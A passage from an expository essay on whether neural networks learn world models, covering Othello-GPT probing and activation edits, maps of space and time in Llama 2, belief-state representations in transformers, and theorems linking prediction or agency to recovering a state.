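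The synthetic-game network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li's team trained a network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves.

The researchers then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabeled at least 20 percent of the squares, but a probe with one hidden layer mislabeled only 1.7 percent. A nonlinear probe might compute the board by itself, so they also tested it on an untrained network, where it mislabeled at least 25 percent. The information must therefore come from what the network had learned.

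Li's team tested whether the network used this information by editing it. If square E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe classified E6 as black, then let the network continue. Later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board, so the team repeated the edit at each layer up to the last.

They did this for 1,000 boards that can occur in play and 1,000 that can't. For an edited board with ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten top-ranked moves and counted as errors the illegal moves on the list and the legal moves missing from it. The average was 0.12 errors per board for possible boards and 0.06 for impossible ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. Each illegal move on the list displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and the whole list was correct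 for at least 94 percent of the possible boards and 97 percent of the impossible ones.

The impossible boards are the better evidence because no sequence of legal moves leads to them. The network can't have learned which moves are legal there from any game, so some part of it must compute the legal moves from the board.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labeled. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabeled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. A linear probe on the same network then classified up to 99.6 percent of the squares correctly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such a probe succeeds even on a single-layer Othello network.

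Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. On black's turns +1 means black, and on white's turns it means white. A linear probe uses the same weights on every turn, so it can't recover the color, which depends on the activation multiplied by whose turn it is. It can still find the occupied squares. On average about 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that found the occupied squares and guessed their colors would be correct on about 76 percent of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored 75 percent.

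The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction $p$ to the activations $x$ at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, p .$$

This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The network also has a way to find legal moves without using its representation of the board. From about the middle of the game, it often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the network's moves at this stage, which suggests that it uses both methods together.

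Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, on the same games. With the full synthetic dataset, fewer than 0.1 percent of each model's moves were illegal. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3 to 6 percent.

Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear mapping that would align different models' activations, rather than using board probes, and found similarities of 69 to 97 percent. This seems to be weaker evidence for a board representation than the earlier studies provided, although Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. Models trained on the same move sequences could share many features besides the board, such as the latest move or the stage of the game. The models in this comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and 15 to 38 percent of their top-ranked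 moves were still illegal, so they are unlikely to have shared an accurate representation of the board.

### Many local rules

Being able to decode the board from a network's activations doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 blog post by jylin04 and colleagues, examined individual neurons in the network trained on synthetic games and found many separate rules, each for a small part of the board.

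One neuron responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward that player owning them. This is usually right, because a disc on A4 captures discs on B4 and C4 if the same player already holds D4. But the neuron's response doesn't depend on who owned the discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The neuron applies this rule only to these squares, although the same rule would work anywhere on the board.

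The researchers found similar specialization in how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected 75 percent of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) confirmed that many neurons follow compact rules and that changing these neurons alters the network's moves predictably. It also found computation spread across many neurons.

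The post's evidence does not rule out that the network also has a single general algorithm. But the architecture prevents the network from using the obvious one, which is to update the previous board after each move, as a person does. A transformer completes its representation of the previous board only in its later layers, too late for the early layers to use at the next move. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board one move at a time would take as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. A commenter on the post therefore thought that a collection of local rules might be close to the best this network could do.

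These findings are compatible with a board representation, since the rules together produce a board that the network uses. They matter more for generalization, because a network that learns the capture rule separately for each part of the board can get it right in some places but not others. What it learns about one row doesn't help with the next.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that this is typical of deep learning, where networks track real regularities but often in fragments that are reliable only locally. In one of his experiments, however, a network learned a general rule. He trained a small transformer on 60 percent of all possible pairs of numbers to add each pair and give the remainder after division by 113. It soon answered the training pairs correctly but failed on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs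 rose sharply to nearly 100 percent. A reader of the Othello post suggested looking for a similar change in the Othello network.

### A definition based on activations

The Othello experiments fit a definition that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set out as a diagram:

$$\begin{array}{ccccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;f_1\;} & Z & \xrightarrow{\;f_2\;} & Y \\ {\scriptstyle \alpha}\big\uparrow & & \big\downarrow{\scriptstyle g} & & \\ W & \xrightarrow{\;\varphi_1\;} & M & & \end{array}$$

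Here the world $W$ is a game of Othello. The observation function $\alpha$ records the game as a list of moves, which is the input $X$. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the moves into activations $Z$, and the rest, $f_2$, turns those into the output $Y$, a probability for each next move. $M$ is a list of the 64 squares, each marked "mine", "yours" or "empty".

There are two ways to fill in that list. A person can look at the board and write down what is on each square, which is the function $\varphi_1$. Or the person can give the moves to the network and apply a probe $g$ to its activations. The activations contain a world model if both methods give the same list,

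$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha ,$$

and if $\varphi_1$ and $g$ are both simple. For $g$, "simple" often means linear. Without this restriction the definition would be empty, because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the board from almost any record of the moves.

Vafa and colleagues' map $\phi$ from inputs to states corresponds to $g \circ f_1$. The two groups therefore mean much the same thing by a world model, but they disagree about what evidence shows that a network has one.

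To exclude trivial cases, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it directly from the input. Knowing which squares are occupied doesn't qualify, because a square is occupied once its symbol has appeared in the list. Ownership is harder, since later moves can capture a disc many times. The probe's error rate of about 25 percent on the untrained network is what we would expect if it could find the occupied squares but only guess who owned them.

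This condition matters for physical systems too. Floris Takens proved that if a system's state has $n$ dimensions, $2n+1$ successive measurements of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct it. The input may therefore already contain an equivalent of the state before the network processes it. Internò and colleagues checked for this kind of problem by including a comparison with a linear probe on the raw coordinates.

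The model is *emergent* if no simple function can compute it from the output either. Sentiment in the activations of a network trained to classify reviews as positive or negative is not emergent, because the output already gives the sentiment. Othello-GPT, as Li's team called its network, meets the condition because many different boards allow the same legal moves.

Finally, the model is *causal* if it affects the output. In the strongest version, $M$ determines the output completely, while in a weaker one it determines some aspect of it. A 2017 network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews meets the weaker version. One of its neurons tracked sentiment, and fixing that neuron's value made the generated text positive or negative, though it didn't determine each character. The Othello edits also meet the weaker version, because the set of legal moves changes with the board.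 But the Othello network seems to have a second way of finding legal moves late in the game, which counts against the strongest version.

### Maps inside language models

Researchers can also read a rough map of the world from language models' activations. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of places, people, works and events, and trained linear probes on the activations to predict their coordinates or dates. The scores below are for the largest model, on names not used to train the probes.

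| Dataset | Number of names | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| News headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out a weakness in this evidence. The model might represent only which country each place is in, and the probe could learn from its training data where each country lies, then put every place at the center of its country. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the error as the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give an error of 0.5. Leaving countries out raised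 the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but at the wrong distance, which they considered weak evidence that the model represents location and not just country.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg question whether such a map meets the "learned" condition, because simple counts of which words appear near each other already contain some geography. Names of places in the same region tend to appear near the same words for language, food and weather. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much can be predicted from this kind of information by replacing Llama 2's activations with static word vectors. These are based on the words that appear near each word, and they stay the same in every context. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors. On Gurnee and Tegmark's data, these vectors predicted coordinates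 with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57.

Llama 2 did much better, but mostly because it put places in the right country and people in the right century. None of the methods ordered items well within a country or century, which a map or timeline should do. Some of Llama 2's advantage also came from recognizing which place or person a name referred to. Barenholtz's static vectors for individual Wikipedia articles matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on years of death.

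Llama 2 may still pass the "learned" condition. Its input is a name such as "Lake of the Ozarks", and no simple function of those words gives the lake's coordinates, so the model must have acquired the information in training. But the comparison shows that it could have acquired much of it by summarizing which words occur together, without working out where places are in relation to one another.

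Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word counts produce maps at all. Suppose words $i$ and $j$ refer to positions $x_i$ and $x_j$ in space or time, and how often they appear together depends only on the distance between these positions:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big).$$

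Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the two words occur near each other, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their individual probabilities, and $C$ is a function of distance. Karkada and colleagues proved that word vectors trained on such text vary as sine and cosine waves of position. The vectors for months form a circle because December is next to January. For years and places, slow waves give a rough position and faster ones add detail, so a linear probe can recover a date or coordinate as a weighted sum of these waves.

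The circular pattern remained when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. Many other words also vary with the time of year, so their relations to the months preserve the circle. The season acts as a latent variable, a quantity that shapes the data without appearing in them directly. These statistics have a map-like structure because of the world the text describes, so the opposition between "mere statistics" and a representation of the world is too sharp.

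Other work has also found curves in these representations. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used a probe designed for curved structures and found them for both time and space in Llama 2. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that text embeddings seem to encode longitude nonlinearly, which is unsurprising because longitude wraps around the globe.

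There is less evidence that language models use these maps. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in Llama 2 whose activation followed the release dates of songs, films and books. When they set the activation to different values, the model changed its predictions of the decade in which a famous song, film and book were released. This is causal evidence, but it covers one neuron and three works, and predicting a decade requires only a coarse timeline.

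### Readable but unused

A probe can also find a quantity that has no effect on the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested six open-weight models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on counting items in a prompt. The researchers looked for the count with linear probes, then copied in activations from a second prompt with a different count. Copying only the component the probe used never changed the answer to the second prompt's. Copying the model's whole final-layer state did, even when they set the probe's component back to its original value.

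Copying the whole final layer was almost certain to work, because the next token depends on nothing else. The readable component made no difference either way, which is more informative, because it means the models evidently represented the count in some other form.

The study also tested whether the models could track objects as they swapped places. Their tracking broke down at three or more swaps, but they could still report the last swap and could use the current arrangement if the prompt stated it. The models therefore had trouble updating the state rather than using it. If the text records every change, a model can still rebuild the state by reasoning through the changes before answering.

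The effect of an edit also depends on where researchers make it. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model had to work out which state or country a city was in. Probes could read the state or country both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt, but swapping this information at the city's name redirected the answer more often. Because of such cases, researchers commonly use probes to shortlist parts of a network, then test those parts with interventions, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes.

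### Why a readable state may not guide generalization

Even a state that a network uses for its original task may have little influence on what it learns next. A small example shows how. Suppose one activation is 0.1 if a certain square is "mine" and −0.1 if it is "yours". Another is 1 if the last move was on the left half of the board and −1 if it was on the right. We want to predict a label that depends only on who owns the square, but have just two examples:

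| Owner of the square | Last move | Activations | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | Left | (0.1, 1) | 1 |
| Yours | Right | (−0.1, −1) | −1 |

Both activations fit the labels. A linear readout trained by gradient descent from zero learns a weight of about 0.10 on the square's state and 0.99 on the last move. It relies almost entirely on the last move because that activation is larger. For a new position where the square is "mine" but the last move was on the right, it predicts −0.98, which gives the wrong label.

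A probe trained on thousands of varied positions would find weights of 10 and 0 and predict the owner perfectly, because it has enough examples to distinguish the owner from the last move. The readout with two examples uses the same activations, but its output follows whichever feature is larger.

Fine-tuning a whole network is more complicated, but the same thing can happen. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tune an Othello network on 100 arbitrary labels, it can extrapolate from something other than the board, even if the board can be read from its activations.

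A probe that reads the board from a network's activations may also get part of it wrong. The best probe on the championship network misread 9.4 percent of squares, an average of about six per board. A network with that many squares wrong would confuse different positions, which is consistent with its poor distinction score. Even at 99.6 percent accuracy per square, a probe would read only about 77 percent of whole boards correctly if its errors were independent. A state that is readable at one point in a sequence can also become harder to read later, as the taxi's position did on long rides.

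### Internal and behavioral criteria

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't accept behavior alone as a test because a look-up table for tic-tac-toe would be correct after every history. This is a good objection to the compression and distinction tests, which compare only outputs, because the table would pass both.

Taken literally, the paper's own definition also admits a lookup table. A network could have one neuron for each possible move sequence, with only the current sequence's neuron active. A linear probe can give each neuron its own weights, so some linear function would read the board correctly every time. The paper suggests a control for this, which is to replace the first part of the network with a random function and try again. A probe would work just as well if the neurons were assigned to sequences at random, so its success couldn't be credited to the original network. Testing the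 probe on new sequences would also expose the table, because the probe would have no useful weights for their neurons.

The same objection doesn't apply to the inductive bias probe. If a lookup table has a separate neuron for each history, training it on 100 labeled histories doesn't help it label the rest. It would therefore fail the probe, even though the probe tests only outputs.

Vafa and colleagues object to probes because many state maps can be readable from the same activations. The objection applies to Othello-GPT. A nonlinear probe can read discs as black or white, a linear one can read them as "mine" or "yours", and another can read which discs the last move flipped. What researchers find depends partly on which labels they try. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two bodies. The neuron could count as a nonlinear representation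 of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravity.

Interventions partly address this objection because they show which readable features affect the output, though sometimes more than one does. Nanda and colleagues also changed the network's moves by removing the feature for flipped discs, which cut the average number of errors from 1.69 to 0.49. And these edits test the network only on the task it was trained on.

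Researchers could combine the two approaches by fine-tuning an Othello network on a few labeled boards and then editing one square in its activations. If the predicted label changed to match the edited board, the network would be using the board state to extrapolate. If its predicted legal moves changed but the label did not, the network would be using the board state for Othello but not for the new task.

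## When must a good predictor or a capable agent contain the state?

Theoretical results partly answer whether good prediction requires a world model in general, which experiments on particular networks can't settle. An optimal predictor must distinguish any two pasts that lead to different futures. An agent that achieves enough long-term goals must make choices that reveal its environment's dynamics. But neither result determines how a network represents this information or shows that the network would use it for a new task.

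### Predicting the next symbol of a proof

In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, Williamson (2026) illustrates the informal argument with a page from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. He hides one symbol in a proof and asks the reader to guess it. The surrounding paragraph shows that the symbol probably stands for a point, but not which point. A reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be nearly certain of the answer. Williamson concludes that a system that predicts the next token very well "necessarily has some sort of understanding". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the stronger claim that if you predict the next token well, "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

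The argument assumes that the text is new to the system. A model that had memorized Hartshorne's book could fill in the symbol without any geometry. Memorization helps little with most new text, because even short phrases are often unique. Williamson's example is "tickled an echidna", for which Google found no results.

It also assumes that the system predicts well at the tokens where understanding matters, and an average score may barely reflect those tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on following a proof, and a predictor that can't follow it divides its probability equally among four candidates. Its penalty at that token is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, compared with almost zero for a reader who follows the proof. Averaged over the thousand tokens, the difference is only 0.0014. So "very good" has to mean either extremely close to optimal on average or good on these tokens in particular.

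### What an optimal predictor has to retain

The argument becomes precise if we replace "understanding" with the information from the past that a predictor needs. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, calls a summary $S_t$ of the tokens so far predictively sufficient if

$$P(X_{t+1} \mid X_1, \dots, X_t) = P(X_{t+1} \mid S_t).$$

In other words, someone who has the summary gains nothing for predicting the next token by also seeing the full history.

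In Chedid's example, someone picks one of two biased coins at random and keeps tossing it. One coin lands on A 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. The sequence AAB has probability 0.128 with the first coin and 0.032 with the second, so after AAB the first coin is four times as likely as the second. The probability that the next toss is A is therefore $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. ABA and BAA lead to the same prediction, because it depends only on the number of A's minus the number of B's.

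The probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 are a belief state, like the one for the listener who tuned in late to the agent on the line. The coin stays the same throughout, but in most systems the hidden state changes. A hidden Markov model describes such a system with a matrix $T^{(x)}$ for each token $x$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a system in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, the belief after seeing $x$ is

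$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The numerator combines the old belief with the evidence from the new token, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small process from Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, shows why a predictor needs more than its current prediction. The process repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has these beliefs about what comes next:

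| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 with probability 2/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | always 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | always 1 |

The best prediction for the next token is the same after "0, 1" as after "1, 0". But if that token is 0, the best predictions for the token after it are opposite. A predictor that reads one token at a time and has merged the two histories can't separate them again, because both continue with the same token.

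The same reasoning applies to any process. If two pasts imply different probabilities for the future, their next-token probabilities will differ after some continuation. A predictor that must be right at every step therefore has to distinguish the two pasts. For finite automata, predicting the legal next tokens exactly is equivalent to recovering the automaton. Belief states extend this idea to probabilities and to states that the observer can't identify with certainty.

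Optimal prediction doesn't require any other distinctions. A perfect predictor of the simulated orbits around a fixed star, for example, could ignore the planets' masses.

Real predictors are not optimal, so it matters how much a missing distinction costs. Chedid uses a formula that splits a model's excess loss, meaning its average penalty beyond that of a perfect predictor, into two parts:

$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{I(X_{t+1};\, X_{1:t} \mid S_t)}_{\text{information missing from the summary}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^S_t \,\|\, \hat p_t)\big]}_{\text{poor use of the summary}}.$$

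Here $p^S_t$ is the best possible prediction from the summary, $\hat p_t$ is the model's actual prediction, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average extra log loss from using one distribution in place of the other. Suppose two equally common histories have next-token probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), but the model gives them the same summary. The best prediction it can make from that summary is (0.5, 0.5), which raises the average loss by 0.368 nats per token compared with predicting from the full history. If it predicts (0.6, 0.4) instead, the loss rises by another 0.020. Training the output layer alone could remove the 0.020 but not the 0.368.

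Neither part can be negative, so if a model's excess loss is 0.01, the information it is missing about the next token is at most 0.01 on average. This is a useful guarantee for a nearly optimal predictor, but a weak one for distinctions that rarely matter for prediction. Applying it also requires knowing how well a perfect predictor would do, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

### Belief states inside transformers

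Shai and colleagues tested whether trained transformers represent belief states. They generated data from small hidden Markov models, calculated the correct belief state after every input, and used linear regression to look for it in the transformers' activations.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state is three probabilities, which we can plot as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The possible belief states of Mess3 form a fractal. The regression found a two-dimensional projection of the transformer's 64-dimensional activations that shows nearly the same fractal. This pattern emerged gradually during training. A regression fitted to only 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression put every point near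 the center of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply an artifact of the regression.

Mess3 can't show whether the network retains more than it needs for the next token, because its next-token probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs. In the second process, the two geometries differ. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations of these states matched distances between the beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token probabilities ($R^2$ = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished histories that imply the same next-token probabilities.

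The researchers could recover these beliefs only by combining activations from all the layers. The final layer only has to produce the next prediction, so it can drop distinctions that matter for later predictions.

An optimal recurrent network must keep all the relevant distinctions in its running summary, but a transformer can access the earlier tokens at every step, so the theory doesn't strictly require it to keep them. Shai and colleagues therefore hypothesize that a transformer must represent the distinctions somewhere across its layers at each position. Good prediction also doesn't require the beliefs to be linearly readable. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the linear pattern in trained transformers is a result of training.

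These processes are also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. In a board game or a language, the belief state would have far more dimensions than the network has activations, so the network would have to compress it. The study didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like the formula above. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that when transformers process such sequences, their intermediate layers contain fractals related to the optimal beliefs but distinct from them. They attribute the difference to the architecture's constraints on belief updating.

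### Walkers on a grid

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), a study from Leipzig, found that transformers and recurrent networks represent the state differently even when they predict equally well. This suggests that prediction does not determine the form of the representation.

In the study, a walker on a square grid takes 20 steps, each left, right, up or down, and must end at a given point. Every complete path that meets the conditions for that endpoint is equally likely. The networks see up to seven moves and predict the next one. The current position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict everything that follows.

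Suppose the walker has to be back at its starting point after 20 moves, and after five moves it is three squares to the right of that point. It could have reached that square in 25 ways, and the correct prediction for the next move is the same for all of them. The walker moves left with probability 0.36, right with probability 0.16, and up or down with probability 0.24 each. Left is the most likely move because the walker has to get back.

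The researchers used three versions of the task: one with a single endpoint, one with two possible endpoints, and one that adds obstacles. They placed the obstacles so that at three squares the only possible moves are up and down, with the same probabilities at each square, although the paths from these squares differ later. As in the three-bit task, a network that represented only the next move could represent these squares identically.

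All the transformers reached essentially the lowest possible loss. Just after the first attention layer, three numbers accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in their activations: the horizontal and vertical position, each divided by the number of steps, and the logarithm of the number of steps. At this stage, the activations had nearly the same geometry in the well-trained networks for all three tasks, with similarity scores of 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1. Later layers converted these activations into predictions for each task, and the similarity fell sharply.

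The attention layer averages all the moves so far, weighting them roughly equally. After "right, right, up", the average move is 2/3 to the right and 1/3 up, which is the walker's position divided by three.

The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks to the same loss. Linear probes could read the position and the number of steps from these networks too, but the three numbers explained only part of the variation in their activations, which mixed the state with other information. Both kinds of network had to track the state to make their predictions, but only the transformers had a separate stage for it.

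This is good evidence that the architecture influences how a network represents a state, but weaker evidence that the transformers discovered anything. The walker's position is the sum of its moves, so a simple function can compute it directly from the input. By the criterion of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, a representation of that position would hardly count as learned, whereas a representation of who owns an Othello disc would. The study also didn't test the networks on longer walks or other unfamiliar inputs, where a separate representation of the state might help.

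### Many descriptions of the same data

Predicting the data perfectly doesn't determine which hidden variables produced them. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same process. They get a unique answer by choosing a minimal model, but that choice is a convention for describing the process.

*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from a more general form of the problem, in which the data $x$ come from latent variables $z$ through an invertible function, $x = \psi(z)$. By a known lemma, some invertible transformation turns the latent variables into independent variables with standard normal distributions. Rotating those variables leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If we rotate them and then undo the first transformation, we get new latent variables that have the same distribution as the originals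 and explain the data equally well. The original variables are therefore non-identifiable, which means that no amount of data of this kind can single them out.

For example, suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Then

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

are also independent standard normal variables, and we can calculate either pair from the other. A model that used $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ would need a different function to generate $x$, but it would produce exactly the same data.

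This is less of a problem for world models in Vafa and colleagues' sense, because an invertible change of variables preserves which inputs share a state. However, it changes which functions of the state are simple. For example, a label equal to $z_1$ depends on one variable in the original description but on both variables in the transformed one. A learner that prefers simple functions could therefore extrapolate differently from the same few labels depending on which description it uses, as it could with Kepler's and Newton's descriptions of an orbit.

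### When a shared representation pays

Zhang and colleagues also rely on the preference for simple functions to address this problem. Two solutions can fit the data equally well but differ in simplicity, so a learner with this preference may still settle on one set of variables.

To measure simplicity, Zhang and colleagues write all quantities as lists of bits, each −1 or 1. Any function of such bits is a weighted sum of products of them, and its degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any product. For example, $x_1 + x_2$ has degree 1 and $x_1x_2x_3$ has degree 3. When a network calculates something in several stages, they add the degrees of all the functions involved. They assume that the network finds the solution with the lowest total. Earlier studies found that many kinds of network tend toward functions of low degree.

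A network can solve a task directly from the input, or first calculate the latent variables and then solve the task from them. With only one task, the direct solution is never more complex. Suppose the task is to output a latent bit $z_1$ that equals $x_1x_2x_3$. The direct solution has complexity 3. The indirect solution also has to calculate $z_1$, along with all the other latent bits, and then copy $z_1$ to the output.

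With many tasks, the network needs to calculate the latent variables only once. Let $s_i$ be the amount by which having them lowers the degree of task $i$, and let $d$ be the number of latent bits. Zhang and colleagues proved that

$$\text{cost of direct solutions} - \text{cost of shared solution} \;\ge\; \sum_i s_i - d^2.$$

The representation has $d$ outputs, each of degree at most $d$, so its total degree is at most $d^2$. Once sharing the representation reduces the degree elsewhere by more than $d^2$ in total, the shared solution is certain to have the lower total degree.

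Suppose there are 10 latent bits, and each task has degree 8 when solved directly and degree 3 when solved from the latent bits. Using the latent bits lowers the degree by 5 per task, while the representation adds at most 100 to the total degree.

| Number of tasks | Direct solutions | Shared solution, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 103 |
| 10 | 80 | 130 |
| 20 | 160 | 160 |
| 21 | 168 | 163 |

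The theorem therefore guarantees that the shared representation is favored only when there are more than 20 tasks. Fewer tasks are enough if the difficulty of calculating the latent bits is below the upper limit.

This explains why a network might learn some shared representation, but not why it would learn the right one. If the tasks are drawn uniformly at random from all possible functions, every invertible recoding of the latent variables is equally good on average, because each recoding makes some tasks simpler and others more complicated, and the effects cancel. This result is related to the no-free-lunch theorem for learning algorithms.

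The result changes if tasks that are simple in terms of the true latent variables come up more often. Zhang and colleagues proved that, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the simplest solution then recovers the latent bits exactly, apart from their order and sign. Even a slight bias toward simple tasks is enough. The proof requires some tasks of degree 1, whose answer is in effect a single latent variable, but the researchers conjecture that this condition is often unnecessary.

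Under this result, the right variables depend on the tasks. If most of the tasks were simple functions of an ellipse's parameters, the theorem would favor those parameters over positions and velocities. The next position on a fixed orbit is easy to predict with either set of variables, so that task gives little reason to prefer positions and velocities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction on broad text combines a great many tasks, which would make language models better candidates for recovering the state than the orbit model. They don't show that these tasks have the right mixture, or that training finds the simplest solution.

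The architecture also matters, because it determines which functions are easy for a model to represent. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the activation functions (the fixed nonlinear steps between adjustable weights) in a transformer's feedforward layers with $x$ or $x^2$. The modified transformer and an ordinary one both fitted their training data on thrown and colliding objects almost perfectly, but the modified one made smaller errors for objects with unfamiliar speeds and sizes.

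### What an agent's choices reveal

Unlike a predictor, an agent has to choose between actions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a world model in the reinforcement-learning sense, meaning an approximation to its environment's transition function.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities don't change over time. It also assumes that the agent can see which state it is in and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

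A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. A subgoal might be to reach a certain state or to take a certain action there. The goal's depth $n$ is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent was built or trained.

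Write $P$ for the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. From the agent's choices alone, it is possible to calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof turns the agent's choices into a series of bets. Suppose the lily pads are slippery, so that when the frog on pad 2 jumps right, it reaches pad 3 with probability 0.7. We want to find this number by watching a perfect agent that controls the frog. We offer it a choice between two goals, each of which involves returning to pad 2 and jumping right ten times:

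- begin by staying put, and then have at most $k$ of the ten jumps succeed;
- begin by moving, and then have more than $k$ of them succeed.

The agent can't influence how many jumps succeed, so it can only bet on the likelier outcome. Its first action reveals its bet. With $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so the agent bets on more than six. With $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it switches to betting on at most seven. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can conclude that the probability that a jump succeeds is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More attempts would narrow the range.

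In general, $m$ attempts make a goal of depth $2m + 1$. The bound for a transition with probability 0.5 is as follows.

| Failure rate | Depth 51 (25 attempts) | Depth 201 (100 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Making the goals four times as long halves the possible error. Even an agent that performs far below the optimum reveals its environment if it maintains that performance on long enough goals. Rare events are harder to recover. If a transition has probability 0.01, the possible error for a perfect agent at depth 201 is about as large as the probability itself, so the agent's choices might not show that the transition exists.

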